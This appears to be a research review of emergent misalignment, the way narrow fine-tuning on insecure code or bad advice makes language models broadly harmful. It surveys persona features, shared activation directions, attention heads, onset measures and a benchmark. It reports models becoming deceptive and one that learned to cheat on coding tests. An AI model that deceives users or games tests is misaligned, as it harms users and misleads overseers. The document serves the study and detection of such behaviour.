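| The model's one wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Making quick money | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Being fed up with a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

The pretrained model gave its most harmful answers to the last two questions, but the insecure-code model remained fairly safe on them. On the first three, the insecure-code model was worse than the pretrained model. Across larger sets of questions and several fine-tunes, scores before alignment and after narrow training correlated at only about 0.3. These results don't fit a simple return to pretrained behaviour, although the pretrained model's scores are harder to compare because it isn't trained to answer questions.

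### The case for a trait already in the model

Emergent misalignment also occurs in a model with no refusal training to lose, which is strong evidence against the loss of refusals as the main cause. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, concentrated in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as the safety-trained version. However, the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning might have eroded that.

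To find out what had changed inside the safety-trained model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then added or subtracted each one to see whether it controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

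This feature could give an early warning of misalignment. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model had become more deceptive but scored zero on the main misalignment questions. The developer could therefore check such features after a short trial run on the medical notes, but would first need to find the features in their own model.

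In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found evidence for both explanations in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and the model's identity as an assistant.

Nadaf looked for the trait in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activation defined a four-dimensional subspace for each of four topics, including code. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random ones.

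Adding this persona subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But the model also no longer learned to give the bad advice in the training data, so the intervention may have blocked the training itself and not just its effect on unrelated answers.

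Removing the subspace from the weight gradients instead had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the intervention. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so the comparison isn't exact. The results may differ because a layer can produce more activation along a direction without changing its own weights, if its inputs from earlier layers change. A developer who monitored only weight changes along the persona directions could miss this increase.

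### Whether different fine-tunes share one direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a single direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues reported that adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and that removing it made many misaligned models safer. The directions from different fine-tunes mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other. Soligo and colleagues later argued that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment confined to one topic, which would help explain why it spreads.

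*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features must overlap in direction. If two features have a cosine of 0.3, strengthening one by 1 also adds 0.3 along the other. According to Zhang and colleagues, Minegishi and colleagues compared training examples with a harmful direction and confirmed that a shared geometric space pushes the model's answers towards harm.

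However, the convergence may depend on using similar training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in an Olmo model, but −0.04 between the directions from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

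Li and colleagues conclude that there may be no universal misalignment direction. Wang and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, that models trained on different datasets may share some features but combine them differently. The toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o after training on either insecure code or bad advice, but the code-trained model had the most distinctive mix of features. A direction found with one kind of data may therefore not detect or prevent misalignment caused by another.

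### What the starting model can predict

Li and colleagues give the clearest example of a forecast. For each test prompt, they measured the cosine distance between its activation in the starting model and the average activation of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average Spearman correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

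These correlations overstate the accuracy of individual predictions because Li and colleagues averaged the harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. If the variation between prompts is independent, a correlation of 0.7 between groups of 20 could come from a correlation of only about 0.2 between single prompts. They also report the correlation at the best layer for each combination, though the pattern held across many layers.

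For the advice datasets, distance also partly reflects how open-ended a question is. The closest prompts tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code dataset did not show this pattern, so open-endedness can't explain all the results. Distance also did not predict the effect of rewording a question or adding random tokens to it, even though these small changes could greatly alter how harmful the answer was.

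Zhang and colleagues predicted harmlessness scores from activations on the test questions alone. They projected each activation onto 150 random directions and fitted a weighted sum of the squared projections to the scores after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.22 to 0.52 with activations from the aligned model, and 0.27 to 0.48 with those from the pretrained model. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24.1 points to 16.4.

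The predictor uses activations from before fine-tuning, but it counts as an early reading here because fitting its weights requires scores from the fine-tuned model. It also uses no information about the training data. It may mostly reflect which questions are easily disturbed, as the sceptics' record of past forgetting does.

Zhang and colleagues found that the more a question's activations lay within the main directions of the training prompts' activations, the more similarly the two sets of activations changed. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the final layer, it explained only 26%. But predicting how activations change isn't the same as predicting how harmful the answers become.

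Both kinds of prediction rank questions within one training run. They could help the developer decide which questions to test first after training on the medical notes, but choosing between datasets requires a comparison across runs. Nadaf provides some evidence that a first gradient step is unsuitable for that comparison. The step predicted how much the preference for misaligned answers would change on each question, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80 through 375 steps. But the gradient of ordinary chat data pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the gradient of insecure code did (cosines of 0.023 and 0.019), so ranking datasets by this cosine would have rated the harmless chat data as more dangerous.

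The gradients that Reddy and colleagues computed before training also barely separated insecure from secure code. Springer and colleagues' Overlap Score did better on bad advice, but it can only be computed after training because it requires the finished weight change.

Misalignment also depends on how well the model learns the bad data. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and the model was generally more misaligned when its training loss was lower. On 320 questions about harm, training loss and alignment scores correlated at 0.84. A geometric predictor therefore also has to predict misalignment better than training loss does.

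### Shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components that misaligned models share. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the activations towards misalignment.

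Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Random selection from 368 candidates would almost never produce even one such match. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model. The first column of results below covers 168 prompts, and the other three cover the nine prompts used for this test.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, 168 prompts | Nine prompts, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
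|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 34.5% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 27.3% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly contribute to misalignment, especially in the financial and sports models, but they don't account for all of it. Part of what they pass on may come from changes in earlier layers. The outputs of the three shared heads were partly interchangeable between models. Replacing them with another model's outputs recovered, on average, 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

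All three models started from the same weights and learned from similar kinds of bad advice, so the result doesn't show that models trained on code or other architectures use the same heads. The result also fits either explanation, since the heads could carry a stronger harmful trait or a weaker restraint. If it holds more widely, a developer could use deliberately bad data to find the heads once, then monitor them in later fine-tunes of the same model.

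### Detecting the onset

Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp turn in the direction of a small LoRA update as misalignment began. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for such a turn while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. If $v_t$ is the LoRA vector at step $t$, their measure is

$$c_t=\cos(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t)$$

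The measure is −1 if training continues in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but Rao and colleagues found no correlation with the misalignment rate. In the later phases, it rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was becoming safer or more harmful. Gradient norms didn't reliably mark the onset of misalignment either, though they were generally lower during training on safe advice.

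The comparison for the first phase is weak because the spike came from a run with a single rank-1 adapter, while the cited misalignment rates came from a run with larger adapters throughout the model. The irregular pattern in the later phases is a better reason to doubt that the measure works as a warning.

Rao and colleagues also found a problem with the evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further risky advice could no longer misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported that 35 steps of training on secure code almost eliminated misalignment in GPT-4o. That result would be more convincing with the same control for length.

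### What a single misalignment rate hides

Domingues and colleagues tested how much the usual questions reveal about a model's behaviour. Their benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, and leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For each behaviour, they report

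$$\text{shift}=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

where $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore gives a shift of 0.5.

The misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions correlated well with the average shift (0.84) but was much less informative about which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what sampling noise would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Each fine-tune used only one random seed, so some of the differences might not recur.

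The shift also depended heavily on the starting model. It averaged 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and it had no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its shift. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left an important part of each layer unchanged in 48 of the model's 64 layers. If so, a low rate with LoRA would not show that the medical notes are safe.
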